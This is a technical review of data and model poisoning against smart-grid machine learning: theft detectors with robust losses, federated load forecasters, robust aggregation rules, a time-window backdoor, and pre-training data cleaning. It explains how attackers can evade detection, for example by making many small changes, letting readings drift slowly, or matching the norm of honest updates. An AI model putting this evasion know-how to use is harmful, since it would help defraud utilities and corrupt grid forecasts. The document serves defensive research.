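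$$\psi_{\text{Huber}}(s)=\begin{cases}s & |s|\le b\\ b\,\mathrm{sign}(s) & |s|>b\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \psi_{\text{Cauchy}}(s)=\frac{b^2 s}{b^2+s^2}$$

| Error $s$ | Squared loss | Huber | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1b | 0.1b | 0.1b | 0.099b |
| 0.5b | 0.5b | 0.5b | 0.4b |
| b | b | b | 0.5b |
| 2b | 2b | b | 0.4b |
| 10b | 10b | b | 0.099b |

With squared loss, an error's influence grows without limit as the error gets larger. With Huber loss, the influence stops growing once the error reaches $b$. With Cauchy loss, it falls back towards zero for large errors, so an error of $10b$ has no more influence than one of $0.1b$. Small errors keep most of their influence under both Huber and Cauchy loss.

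Suppose the positive totals are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and $b$ is 1. All three losses give a threshold of 3. If an attacker raises the first total from 1 to 50, the threshold becomes 12.8 with squared loss, 4 with Huber loss and about 3.5 with Cauchy loss. But if the attacker instead adds 1 to every original total, all three thresholds rise to 4. Even with a robust loss, a small shift in all the data has the same effect as a real change in what is normal.

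An attacker who knows that the defender uses the Cauchy loss would therefore avoid large changes. A point has the most influence at a distance $b$ from the threshold, so the attacker would do better to move many totals slightly. In the experiments, $b$ was 0.0002 for Cauchy and 0.0001 for Huber. Some of the tested attacks moved each total by 0.0156, which is 78 times Cauchy's $b$, while others moved each by 0.00035.

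Absolute error offers some protection because its slope has the same size however far a prediction is from the true value, so an attacker who ranks points by influence learns little about which to change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that attacks on the stored totals did more damage with squared loss than with absolute error.

### What undetected theft costs

Bhattacharjee and colleagues judge each loss function by how much money thieves can take without raising an alarm. If $M$ meters each under-report by an average of $\delta$ watts, the daily loss is

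$$\frac{\delta\times M\times 24\times E}{1000}$$

where 24 is the number of hourly readings and $E$ is the price per kilowatt-hour. If 100 meters under-report by 100 watts and electricity costs $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, the utility loses $28.80 a day, or $2,592 over 90 days. Each household gains about $26 in that time.

Like Mashima and Cárdenas, the researchers assume that thieves know how much they can steal without raising an alarm. This tests a detector harder than measuring its detection rate on fixed examples of theft, because if poisoning widens the gap between the thresholds, thieves can exploit it.

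The researchers compared four loss functions in a weighted version of the regression, which penalises totals beyond the threshold more than totals within it. They also tried Huber and Cauchy without the weights. Among both the weighted and unweighted versions, Cauchy allowed losses no larger than the alternatives did under either attack, and unweighted Cauchy did at least as well as weighted Cauchy.

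Cauchy's disadvantage is that it produces more false alarms. The table gives the average number of days between false alarms in a year without theft, so a value of about 364 means roughly one false alarm a year.

| Loss function | No poisoning | Altered meters | Altered totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, weighted | 364 | 365 | 364 |
| Absolute, weighted | 364 | 334 | 337 |
| Huber, weighted | 364 | 314 | 310 |
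| Cauchy, weighted | 45.5 | 115 | 248 |
| Huber, unweighted | 45.5 | 253 | 257 |
| Cauchy, unweighted | 45.5 | 104 | 244 |

Cauchy gives little weight to unusually large totals, whether they come from an attacker or from a genuine but unusual week. Its thresholds are therefore tight, and it raises about eight false alarms a year on clean data. TRIM has a similar weakness when it discards data from a genuine cold spell. Poisoning widens Cauchy's thresholds and makes false alarms rarer, so a long gap between alarms can be a sign that an attack has worked.

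### A change of advice

In 2022, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommended Cauchy for limiting losses, preferably with weights to reduce false alarms. Two of them changed this advice in *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection* (Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee, 2025), which uses data from the same homes and recommends weighted Huber overall. They reason that poisoning is rare, so a utility should give more weight to how the detector performs without it. When poisoning occurs, weighted Huber still limits losses better than squared or absolute error.

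Choosing Huber over Cauchy makes sense if false alarms are expensive. If each one costs $500 to investigate, Cauchy's seven extra alarms would cost $3,500 a year. An attack that made 100 meters each under-report by 100 watts would cost the utility $10,512 a year. Even if Cauchy prevented that entire loss and Huber prevented none of it, the chance of such an attack would have to exceed about one in three each year for Cauchy to be worth the extra cost.

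The 2025 paper also tries to explain which loss suits which attack. When the researchers lowered readings by an average of 100 watts at 40% of the meters, the errors in the poisoned data resembled a double exponential distribution, for which they derive that Huber is the best loss. At 700 watts and 50% of the meters, the errors resembled a *t*-distribution, which has more extreme values and is better suited to Cauchy. But a utility does not know how strong a future attack will be when it chooses a loss function, and 700 watts is far above the 50 to 300 watts in their main tests.

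Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee also offer a proof that Cauchy resists poisoning at least as well as Huber, because its influence function is never larger. This comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because multiplying a loss function by a constant changes its influence but not the threshold it selects. The Cauchy loss they print has twice the influence they use in the proof, so its influence is larger than Huber's for errors below $b$. A fairer comparison is how much a large error counts relative to a small one under each loss. Cauchy is still better by that measure when an attacker makes large changes, but its advantage mostly disappears when the changes are small.

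## Poisoning models that many homes train together

The attacks described so far mostly corrupt a training set stored in one place. In federated learning, each home keeps its own readings and sends the server only model updates. This removes the central database as a target, but anyone who controls one home's equipment can influence the model that every other home uses.

### How homes train a forecaster together

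Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, describe the usual procedure, federated averaging:

1. The server sends every home the same forecasting model.
2. Each home trains the model on its own readings, which changes the weights.
3. Each home sends its new weights, or the changes to them, back to the server. Either version is called an update.
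4. The server averages the updates, weight by weight, to produce the next version of the model.
5. The server sends this version out, and another round begins.

Suppose the weight for the effect of temperature starts at 2.0, and training in three homes moves it to 2.1, 2.2 and 2.6. The server averages these to get a new shared weight of 2.3, without receiving any of the homes' readings.

The server may still be able to work out the readings from the updates. Each update depends on the data behind it, so anyone who sees the update can search for readings that would have produced it. Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn that servers can potentially reconstruct training data this way. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated such a search in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning for Residential Short-Term Load Forecasting*, accurately recovering a consumption record after only ten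 steps. Some systems therefore hide the updates too, which makes poisoning harder to detect.

### False readings and false updates

Here, data poisoning means falsifying a home's readings and letting its normal software train on them, while model poisoning means taking over that software and sending the server any numbers the attacker chooses.

Zhang and Sikdar (2025), in *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning*, explain that data poisoning has limited success because the attacker cannot set the model's parameters directly. The server's averaging also dilutes any single update. With model poisoning, the attacker can compensate for this by sending a larger number. Suppose nine homes send an update of 0.1 for some weight and the attacker, in a tenth home, sends −5. The average is

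$$\frac{9\times 0.1-5}{10}=-0.41$$

so the shared weight moves in the wrong direction, and by four times as much as it should have moved in the right one. Among 1,000 homes, the attacker would have to send about −510 to get the same average. Such a large update is easy to notice if anyone looks.

*Novel Stealth Communication Round Attack and Robust Incentivized Federated Averaging* describes an attack that leaves forecast accuracy unchanged but increases the number of training rounds, which delays decisions that depend on the forecast.

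### Combining updates more safely

The simplest protection is to replace the average with a rule that one extreme update cannot move far. In the ten-home example, the main rules work as follows:

- The median of the ten updates is 0.1, whether the attacker sends −5 or −5,000.
- A trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, which also gives 0.1.
- Krum, a distance-based rule, scores each update by its distance from its nearest neighbours and keeps the one with the best score. The honest updates are identical, while the false one is 5.1 away from all of them, so Krum picks 0.1.
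- Clipping limits the size of every update. With a limit of 1, the −5 becomes −1 and the average is −0.01. With a limit of 0.1, the average is 0.08.
- In a sign-based scheme, each home sends only the direction of its update. Nine homes vote to raise the weight and one votes to lower it, so the server raises it by a fixed step.

A trimmed mean, like TRIM, requires a good estimate of the number of attackers. If two of the ten homes send −5 and the server drops only one value from each end, the trimmed mean is −0.54. The median still works with two attackers but fails as their share approaches one half. How well clipping works depends on the limit chosen.

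Voting on the sign of each update ignores its size. If six homes would lower a weight by 0.01 and four would raise it by 1, the average is an increase of 0.39, but the vote lowers the weight. Attackers have the most influence over weights on which honest homes disagree. If four honest homes vote to raise a weight and two vote to lower it, four attackers can reverse the result by voting to lower it.

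The median and trimmed mean usually treat each weight separately, which Zhang and Sikdar consider a risk. A false update, like a false reading, can pass because each of its values is normal, even if the combination is not.

Zhang and Sikdar propose a rule that calculates each update's overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) and discards the largest and smallest updates. They then design an attack to get past this rule by training a false model to do damage while keeping its size close to that of an honest one. In their tests, the attack succeeded more often than earlier ones. The tests involved classifying power-quality faults, not household load, but the method of evading the filter would be the same.

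### Experiments on grid load

Qureshi, Kim and colleagues tried two poisoning attacks on a federated load forecaster in *On the Performance Impact of Poisoning Attacks on Load Forecasting* (2021), when most such research concerned image recognition. Their follow-up, *Poisoning Attacks against Federated Learning in Load Forecasting of Smart Energy* (2022), found that simple attacks, such as reversing signs or adding noise, substantially reduced the accuracy of a recurrent network, according to Sievers and colleagues. A defence that sorts the updates into clusters made the forecaster much more robust.

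In *Sustainable and Lightweight Defense Framework for Resource Constraint Federated Learning*, Shabbir, Manzoor and colleagues (2024) developed centroid-based averaging, a clustering defence that needs less computation. They tested it on hourly load from PJM, a large American grid operator, divided among ten clients (the participants in federated learning). Each client's load is tens of thousands of megawatts, so it represents a region rather than a home.

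The data attack inverts each day's readings, so that every rise becomes an equal fall. For example, readings of 30, 32 and 31 become 30, 28 and 29. The range of the data changes little. The model attack multiplies the weights in two of the network's three layers by −1. The table shows the shared model's MAPE, which was 2.71% without an attack.

| Clients compromised | Flipped data, plain average | Flipped data, with defence | Flipped weights, plain average | Flipped weights, with defence |
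|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.28% | 2.72% | 4.26% | 2.70% |
| 20% | 13.32% | 2.73% | 29.22% | 2.71% |
| 30% | 14.14% | 2.72% | 37.29% | 2.66% |
| 40% | 16.76% | 2.72% | 48.88% | 2.72% |
| 50% | 18.94% | 2.75% | 69.48% | 2.71% |

Flipped weights do damage partly by shrinking the average. If all ten clients would honestly have sent the same weights, the average falls to 80% of its proper value when one client flips them and to zero when five do. Flipped data did more harm than flipped weights when only one client was compromised, so data poisoning is not always the weaker attack.

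The defence first rounds the weights to eight bits to save energy and storage. It then averages each of the ten clients' weights into a single number and sorts these numbers into two clusters. If the clusters are far enough apart, the server uses only the weights from the larger one. Otherwise, it averages the weights from all the clients. The whole run took 6 minutes, compared with 11 and 16 for two other clustering methods that were about as accurate.

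Summarising a model by the average of its weights can miss an attack. A client that should send weights of 0.5 and −0.3 could swap them, and the average would still be 0.1. Shabbir and colleagues did not test this attack. Their results with 50% false clients are also puzzling. With five honest clients and five false ones, neither group is larger, so the rule gives the server no reason to choose the honest group, yet the error was as low as with no attack.

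### Experiments on homes

Husnoo, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting*, tested sign-based updates on records from Australian homes. They used ten clients, of which 10% to 40% were compromised, and tried false data, false updates and attackers who cooperate. According to Shabbir and colleagues, the method countered these attacks effectively and did better than conventional averaging. But Husnoo and colleagues had shuffled the records and divided them equally, so every client held a similar mixture of data. Sign voting works best when honest clients' updates move a weight in the same direction, which they tend to do when the clients have similar data, but updates from real homes would differ in direction more often.

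Dong and colleagues used data from 30 homes in the Irish smart-meter trial. Three of the homes, or 10%, added 0.2 to the weights they sent in every round. In the proposed defence, homes combine their updates in small groups that change at random, without a central server. After more than 1,000 rounds of attack, the error had risen by only 9%, and plain averaging did worse. This error is the distance between the model's weights and their best values, so it does not measure how much worse a utility's forecasts would be.

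Sievers and colleagues give the most detailed results for homes. They used half-hourly data from 20 Australian homes with solar panels to separately forecast consumption, solar generation and the difference between them. The attacker altered past energy readings that the model uses as inputs. These changes were either random or generated by a second neural network, which the attacker trained to increase the error of a substitute forecaster.

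The table shows the typical error, on rescaled data, for the honest homes under the largest attack.

| | Load, random changes | Load, optimised changes | Solar, random changes | Solar, optimised changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.115 | 0.116 | 0.067 | 0.068 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.139 | 0.169 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Larger groups | 0.119 | 0.117 | 0.080 | 0.092 |
| Weighted average | 0.135 | 0.120 | 0.079 | 0.070 |
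| Retraining at home | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| All three | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

Optimised changes raised the load error by 46% and the solar error by 131%. Sievers and colleagues suggest that solar generation is more vulnerable because it follows a similar pattern in every home, so changes that cause errors in one home's model also cause errors in the others. The effect also varied with the type of network, with load error rising by 62% in a simple network and by 38% in one that blends the outputs of several small specialised networks.

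Half of all the homes in this attack were attackers. Sievers and colleagues describe a single compromised client, but they mean one in each group, and each group had only two homes. Increasing the group size to five cut the attackers' share to 20%, which partly explains the better results in that row.

The weighted average gives less influence to homes whose models predict validation data badly. It worked well against optimised changes but hardly reduced the load error from random ones. It also needs validation data that the attacker has not corrupted, which a server that never receives readings may not have.

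Retraining at home, where each honest home trains the shared model further on its own readings, was more reliable. It removed all the damage and made the load forecasts better than they were without an attack. Part of that gain comes from fitting the model to one home, which should improve its forecasts even when there is no attack. Sievers and colleagues do not compare these results with a model that a home trains alone, so it is unclear how much the retrained models still benefit from training with other homes.

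The researchers also tested a backdoor, in which the attacker alters only readings between 10:30 and 12:30. This made the shared model's load forecasts 9% to 14% worse in those two hours, but only 2% to 5% worse during the rest of the day, a change that could easily go unnoticed in a check of overall accuracy. Retraining at home removed the load backdoor, but weighted averaging did not help. For solar generation, the attack was easier to notice because it also raised the error at other times by 17% to 25%.

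Poisoning threatens anomaly detection as well as forecasting. *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) tested federated anomaly detectors against flipped labels, random changes and changes calculated from the model's gradients, and every type of detector it tried was vulnerable.

### Honest homes that look like attackers

Suppose the tenth home in the earlier example is honest. It is the only one with solar panels, so the power it draws from the grid falls sharply in sunshine, and −5 is the correct update for its data. The server receives the same ten numbers as before, so the median is still 0.1 and the shared model learns nothing about solar panels.

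A heat pump or an electric car can have the same effect, because it changes how a home's load responds to temperature or the time of night. Plain averaging does not solve the problem either, because an update of −0.41 is wrong for the nine ordinary homes and far too small for the tenth. When homes differ this much, one shared model suits few of them, even without an attacker.

The household experiments largely avoid the problem of honest but unusual homes. Dong and colleagues grouped the Irish homes by their pattern of use and drew all 30 from the largest group. Husnoo and colleagues made their clients alike by shuffling, and left solar and other home generation to future work. All the homes that Sievers and colleagues studied had solar panels, so a solar home was not unusual. None of these tests measures how often a defence would discard an honest home because it is unusual.

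One remedy is to train a separate model for each kind of home, so that a solar home's update is compared with those of other solar homes. But smaller groups give each attacker more influence. An attacker who supplies 1% of the updates among 100 homes would supply 20% in a group of five solar homes. Sievers and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, although they assigned homes to groups at random rather than by similarity. An attacker might also imitate a solar home's readings to join the smaller group.

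Another remedy is to let each home adapt the shared model. Rahman, Moriano and Khan (2025), in *Electrical Load Forecasting over Multihop Smart Metering Networks with Federated Learning*, use meta-learning, which looks for a shared starting point that each meter can quickly adjust to its own data. Their goal was to improve accuracy across homes that differ, not to resist attacks. *Personalized poison attack tolerant federated learning for residential load forecasting* addresses both problems. Adapting the model at home has an advantage over filtering because a solar home can correct the model for itself even if the server ignored its update.

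### Updates that nobody can inspect

The median, the trimmed mean and the clustering defences all compare updates from different homes, but encryption that protects privacy is meant to prevent anyone from seeing each home's update.

Dong and colleagues use secret sharing, which splits each update into pieces that reveal nothing separately. Suppose three homes have updates of 4, 6 and 2. Each picks a random straight line that passes through its update at zero, such as $4+7x$, $6-2x$ and $2+3x$. It sends the line's height at $x=1$ to one server, at $x=2$ to a second and at $x=3$ to a third. The first server receives 11, 4 and 5, which total 20, and the second receives 18, 2 and 8, which total 28. The line through these two totals has a height of 12 at zero, and 12 is the sum of the three updates. (The real system uses remainders after division by a very large number, so that a piece gives no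 hint of the update's size.)

If the third home enters −50 instead of 2, the sum becomes −40, and the servers cannot identify which home is responsible. The protocol detects a participant that calculates incorrectly, but not a home that enters a false update and then follows the rules. Sievers and colleagues likewise point out that encryption in general protects updates on their way to the server but does not stop a compromised home from sending a bad one.

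In principle, the servers could calculate a median without revealing the updates. But this involves comparing hidden numbers, which, unlike adding them, requires the servers to communicate, and Dong and colleagues identify communication as the main bottleneck. Their method therefore does not inspect updates, and relies on the changing groups to limit each attacker's reach.

How much small random groups limit an attack depends on how often homes combine their updates. In a plain average of 30 homes, three attackers who each add 0.2 to every weight shift the average by 0.02 per round. If all the homes instead form random groups of three, an honest home shares a group with an attacker in only about 20% of rounds, but one attacker then shifts the group's average by 0.067. Across all rounds, the mean shift for an honest home is about 0.014 per round, only 30% less than with the plain average.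 Dong and colleagues let only some of the homes combine their updates in each round, which further reduces the attackers' influence but also means that honest homes learn from one another less often.

Small groups combined updates quickly, taking 0.16 seconds per round in groups of three and 0.39 seconds in groups of five. The same step took 1.08 seconds when three outside servers handled all 30 homes, and about eight minutes when every home shared pieces with every other. These times come from desktop computers, and a smart meter would be much slower. Accuracy without an attack was almost the same as with plain averaging.

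Grouping homes this way weakens privacy. In a group of three, two homes that cooperate can subtract their own updates from the total and learn the third home's update. With three cooperating attackers among 30 homes, a given honest home has a 0.7% chance of being exposed this way in each round, and about a 52% chance over 100 rounds.

Husnoo and colleagues reconcile privacy and security differently, by limiting what each home can contribute before encryption. Each home sends only the signs of the values in its model update, with random noise added for privacy. It encrypts them with the Paillier system, which lets a server add encrypted numbers without reading them. If every home can contribute only +1 or −1 for each value, the server has less need to inspect individual updates. However, signs leave out the size of each value, and the noise can flip a correct sign. The limit also depends on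 each home encrypting only +1 or −1. A home that controls its own software could encrypt −1,000 instead, unless the system makes it prove that the encrypted number is allowed.

Retraining at home avoids the conflict, because the server does not need to see any individual update. Each home can also check the result by comparing the retrained model's forecasts with its own meter readings. Retraining requires more computation in every home, up to 50 further passes through the data in the experiments by Sievers and colleagues. It also does not protect a home whose own readings have been falsified, because it will fit the model to the false data.

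## Finding false readings before training

A utility can also look for false readings before training, remove or repair them, and train an ordinary model on the result. Unlike TRIM, robust loss functions and safer averaging rules, this does not change how the model learns. One cleaned dataset can then serve a load forecaster, a theft detector and a disaggregation model. However, an ordinary model does not correct detection mistakes. False readings that are missed have their full influence on it, and it never learns from genuine readings that are wrongly flagged.

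Checks differ mainly in whether they compare a reading with the readings of related sensors, with a forecast or a similar day, or with the energy measured further up the power line.

### Separating shared patterns from scattered errors

Readings from related sensors follow similar patterns. The rooms of a house warm up and cool down together, and many homes use most of their electricity in the evening. In a table of readings with a row for each time and a column for each sensor, each column is therefore roughly a mix of a few shared patterns. The table's rank is the number of patterns needed to reproduce it exactly. Mateos and Giannakis (2013), in *Load Curve Data Cleansing and Imputation via Sparsity and Low Rank*, argue that tables of meter readings typically have low rank, because a few broad classes of customer share the same daily and seasonal patterns.

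Readings from a transmission grid can be extremely regular, much more so than a home's electricity use. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of Successive "Unobservable" Cyber Data Attacks in Power Systems*, analysed 20 seconds of data from 23 channels in central New York. Their figures imply that four patterns account for more than 99.99% of the data's sum of squares.

If false readings are rare and scattered, a table of the errors alone is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. The recorded table $Y$ is then the sum of a low-rank table $L$ of true readings and a sparse table $S$ of errors. To separate them, Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, solve

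$$\min_{L,S}\;\lVert L\rVert_*+\lambda\lVert S\rVert_1\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad L+S=Y$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert L\rVert_*$ is the sum of the table's singular values, each of which measures the strength of one pattern. The second term is the sum of the absolute errors, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. Minimising these two sums is a convex problem, whereas minimising the number of patterns and errors directly is NP-hard in general.

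For example, suppose four thermometers all read 20 °C in each of four hours, and an attacker raises one reading to 28 °C. The true table has a single pattern and a nuclear norm of 80. Candès and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, which gives 0.5 here. If the 28 °C is treated as genuine, the total that the method minimises is 88, the nuclear norm of the altered table. If the extra 8 °C is treated as an error, the total is 80 + 0.5 × 8 = 84. No other split gives a lower total, so the method restores the reading to 20 °C.

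### The accelerated proximal gradient method

Billah and colleagues' matrix recovery uses an algorithm from Lin, Ganesh and colleagues (2009), in *Fast Convex Optimization Algorithms for Exact Recovery of a Corrupted Low-Rank Matrix*. It replaces the requirement that the two tables add up exactly to the data with a penalty on the mismatch:

$$\min_{L,S}\;\mu\lVert L\rVert_*+\mu\lambda\lVert S\rVert_1+\tfrac12\lVert Y-L-S\rVert_F^2$$

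The last term is half the sum of the squared mismatches. The smaller $\mu$ is, the more closely the two tables must match the data. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with $L$ and $S$ at zero and a large $\mu$.
2. Move both tables a little further in the direction of their last change. This momentum reduces the number of rounds needed.
3. Subtract the sum of the two tables from the data, and add half of the difference to each table.
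4. Break $L$ down into its patterns and reduce each singular value by $\mu/2$, stopping at zero. If $\mu/2$ is 10, singular values of 80, 6 and 2 become 70, 0 and 0.
5. Move each entry of $S$ towards zero by $\lambda\mu/2$, again stopping at zero. If this amount is 5, errors of 8 and −2 become 3 and 0.
6. Multiply $\mu$ by about 0.9, unless it has reached a preset minimum, and return to step 2. Stop when the solution has settled.

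At first, steps 4 and 5 keep only the strongest patterns and largest errors. As $\mu$ falls, they keep weaker ones too. An earlier algorithm needed about 10,000 rounds, and took more than eight hours on a table with 800 rows and 800 columns. Lin and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of almost 100 in some cases.

### When the recovery is exact

Candès and colleagues prove that their method recovers both tables exactly, with very high probability, under three conditions:

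- Each pattern is spread over many sensors and many times.
- The number of patterns is small compared with the size of the table.
- The errors fill no more than a fixed share of the table, and their positions are random.

The errors can be of any size. But the second condition is hard to meet with few sensors. If $n_1$ is the larger dimension of the table and $n_2$ the smaller, the theorem allows a rank of at most

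$$\rho\,\frac{n_2}{\kappa\,(\log n_1)^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and grows as the patterns become more concentrated, and $\rho$ is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The UCI appliance data have 19,735 rows and, by Billah and colleagues' count, 28 sensors and other sources. The fraction is then at most 0.29, so $\rho$ would have to be at least 3.5 for the theorem to cover even one pattern. For 3,000 homes with a year of half-hourly readings, the fraction can be as high as 31. The method may still work on one house, but the theorem gives little reason to expect it.

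Assuming random positions is also questionable, because an attacker chooses which readings to change. Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009), in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, avoid this assumption by limiting how many errors can fall in any row or column. In Candès and colleagues' simplified version of this limit, a table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns can have at most eight errors in any column, even in the best case. *Robust Matrix Decomposition with Outliers* (2010) proves recovery under weaker conditions, which allow errors in a fixed share of the whole table without assuming random positions.

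### An attack on the same few sensors

Someone who has broken into one thermometer is likely to keep falsifying its readings. Suppose the attacker in the four-thermometer example raises the first thermometer to 28 °C in all four hours. The correct split now gives a total of 80 + 0.5 × 32 = 96, but treating every reading as genuine gives only 89.1, because the altered table still has a single pattern. The method chooses the lower total and so accepts the false readings, which look just like those of a thermometer in a warmer room.

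This attack also satisfies Billah et al.'s condition for false readings in transit, $i = Mv$, if each sensor reports its own measurement. More generally, if $v$ keeps the same proportions over time and $Mv$ affects only a few sensors, the table of errors is both sparse and of rank one. It could then belong in either $L$ or $S$, so the split is not unique. Candès et al. and Chandrasekaran et al. both describe an extreme case in which the errors exactly cancel one column of true readings, leaving it all zeros. No method can recover that column's true readings from the data alone.

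Billah and colleagues altered only temperature sensors and report a successful separation, but the theorem does not explain that result because the errors were not scattered at random.

Gao and colleagues designed a defence against attackers who falsify the same grid sensors continuously. It uses the known relationship between the sensors and the grid's voltages, and penalises each voltage the attacker has falsified over time, instead of each false reading. They prove that, without noise and if the attacker falsifies few enough voltages, the method identifies the affected channels and recovers the readings of all the others. It cannot recover the true readings of the affected channels, because it never receives any.

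The guarantee also assumes that the false changes do not follow the patterns in the true data. If an attacker replaced a home's kitchen temperatures with unrelated numbers, a similar method might identify the thermometer, and the analyst could leave its readings out of the training data. Adding 8 °C to every reading would be much harder to detect if the true temperatures already contain a constant component, as they do in the example.

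Like TRIM, the method can also discard genuine but unusual readings that a forecaster needs to learn from. Mateos and Giannakis list strikes, generator shutdowns and extreme weather among the causes of "bad data", along with faulty meters and attacks. In a single home, an oven used once a week causes a short spike that no other reading explains, so the method may treat it as an error.

Mateos and Giannakis also propose a version in which meters exchange messages with their neighbours and clean their own data, so no central server has to collect the raw readings. This helps privacy, but a compromised meter would also take part in the calculation and could send false messages.

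### Comparison with a forecast or a similar day

A utility can also compare each reading with a forecast, with readings from the same hour on similar days, or with readings from similar homes. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the utility flags the reading and can replace it with the expected value. *Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection for Load Forecasting Under Cyberattacks* uses neural network forecasts for the comparison.

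Attacks that last for many hours are difficult to find because each false reading has other false readings next to it. In 2019, Hong, Meng Yue and Jianhui Wang published a method that finds them by alternating between detection and repair. Suppose an attacker raises six consecutive hourly loads from 100 to 130 MW, and the detector flags only the middle two. The method replaces these two with forecasts of about 100 MW. The false readings on either side are now next to normal values, so the detector is more likely to flag them in the next round. The method repeats these steps until the detector flags nothing new.

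*Assess the Impact and Evaluate the Response to Cybersecurity Issues (AIERCI)* (Yue, 2018) reports results from simulated attacks on utility load, with 500 samples for the different types of attack. Yue does not define the attack parameter, but it is probably the size of the change as a fraction of the true load.

| Attack parameter | False readings missed, detection only | False readings missed, with repair | Genuine readings flagged, detection only | Genuine readings flagged, with repair |
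|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 67.1% | 62.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 42.5% | 30.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 19.6% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 15.7% | 1.5% | 6.6% | 4.7% |

Repair helps a lot with large changes but very little with the smallest ones. With another setting, the same method flagged at most 2.0% of genuine readings, but it missed 20.1% of the false readings in the middle row, compared with 6.9% under the first setting.

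A method with a low false-positive rate can still flag many genuine readings. Suppose an attacker makes small changes to 10% of a year's 8,760 hourly loads. At the rates in the top row, the method with repair would flag about 330 false readings and 170 genuine ones, so about a third of its replacements would be unnecessary. It would leave about 550 false readings in the training data. Household load is more erratic than a utility's, so a household version would probably need wider thresholds and miss more false readings.

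The comparison also depends on a sound forecasting model. If an attacker has already poisoned that model's training data, the method may flag true readings and replace them with false forecasts.

### Gradual change

A detector has to update its baseline as households change. Yue's project also includes a detector that recalculates its thresholds on a rolling basis. But an attacker can exploit such updates by changing the data slowly, as in Mashima and Cárdenas's theft experiments.

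Suppose a utility flags any reading more than 20% above the average for the same hour over the previous four weeks. An attacker raises the readings by 5% a week. Each false reading is at most 13% above the four-week average, so none is flagged, but the recorded load doubles in 15 weeks.

A fixed reference limits this drift. If the utility also flags any reading more than 50% above the same period a year earlier, as in the old Californian rules, it will detect this attack in the ninth week. It will still miss an attacker who raises the readings by only 40% in total, or one who raises them over several years, because last year's readings will also be false. The check may also flag accurate readings from a family that has bought an electric car.

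Comparing a home with similar homes can help identify false readings, because a change in the weather affects all of them while an attack on one meter does not. It helps less if the attacker controls many of the meters, or if something unusual changes everyone's behaviour. *Cyber Risk Identification and Classification‐Based Load Forecasting Tool* (2025) gives the example of Delhi, where the pandemic lockdown changed electricity demand in ways that could look like an attack. A real attack at such a time could also be mistaken for a normal response to the lockdown. The paper's forecasting tool therefore accounts for government restrictions and the severity of the pandemic.

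### Comparison with the feeder total

A feeder is a power line that supplies a group of customers. The energy that enters it must equal the customers' consumption plus the losses in the wires, so a utility with a meter at the start of the feeder can compare that meter's readings with those from the customers' meters. This check requires no assumptions about how people normally behave.

Suppose the customers' meters add up to 140 kWh over an hour and the feeder supplies 150 kWh. Expected losses of 3% account for 4.5 kWh, which leaves

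$$150-4.5-140=5.5\ \text{kWh}$$

unexplained. This figure depends on the estimate of losses. If they are really 2%, the gap is 7 kWh, and if they are 4%, it is 4 kWh. Some of the gap may also come from unmetered supplies, such as street lights, or from inaccurate meters.

Comparing the sum of household readings with the feeder total does not identify which meters are false. A 5.5 kWh shortfall could come from one home under-reporting by that amount or from 55 homes under-reporting by 0.1 kWh each. The comparison also misses false readings that cancel out. If an attacker takes 2 kWh off one home's reading and adds 2 kWh to a neighbour's, the total is unchanged. This would not affect a forecaster trained on the feeder total, but it would corrupt separate models of the two homes.

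An attacker could also move 2 kWh of a home's recorded use from the evening to the night. Comparing daily totals would not reveal this, but comparing hourly totals would show 2 kWh missing in the evening and 2 kWh extra at night.

Tang, Ten and Schneider (2019), in *Inference of Tampered Smart Meters with Validations from Feeder-Level Power Injections*, propose a way to narrow the search for false readings. When a feeder's total does not match its customers' readings, operators use switches to connect part of the feeder to a neighbouring one, or to isolate a part that has its own generator, and then repeat the comparison. If the gap disappears from the first feeder's total, the false readings come from the part they removed. Once the operators have found the right group of customers, they compare each customer's readings with past use, starting where the meters have the most suspicious records.

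Switching is complicated and costly, so the procedure starts only when the gap exceeds 20% of normal consumption. The 5.5 kWh gap is less than 4% of the feeder's supply, too small to start it. On a feeder with 200 similar homes, 40 could report zero without starting the procedure. The researchers demonstrated it on a small virtual network with two feeders, and they give no detection rate. They also assume the feeder's own readings are secure. An attacker who could also change those could make the totals match, as in the earlier example of the two streets.

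### Checking each level of the network

Banerjee, Mitra and Roy Chowdhury (2026), in *EnThM*, propose checks at every level of the metering network. A building's system checks its homes, a neighbourhood's system checks its buildings, and a control centre checks the neighbourhoods. Each level also checks combined consumption, but the main test compares a single home's electric current with a range based on its recent readings and those from a year earlier.

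In the paper's example, the allowed range is 2.1 to 15.5 amps, so the method flags a false reading of 25 amps. But a thief wants to report using less electricity than they did, and someone who used 12 amps and reported 3 would stay within the range. Comparing each building's reported total with the reading from a separate meter could reveal the missing 9 amps, but the experiment did not test this.

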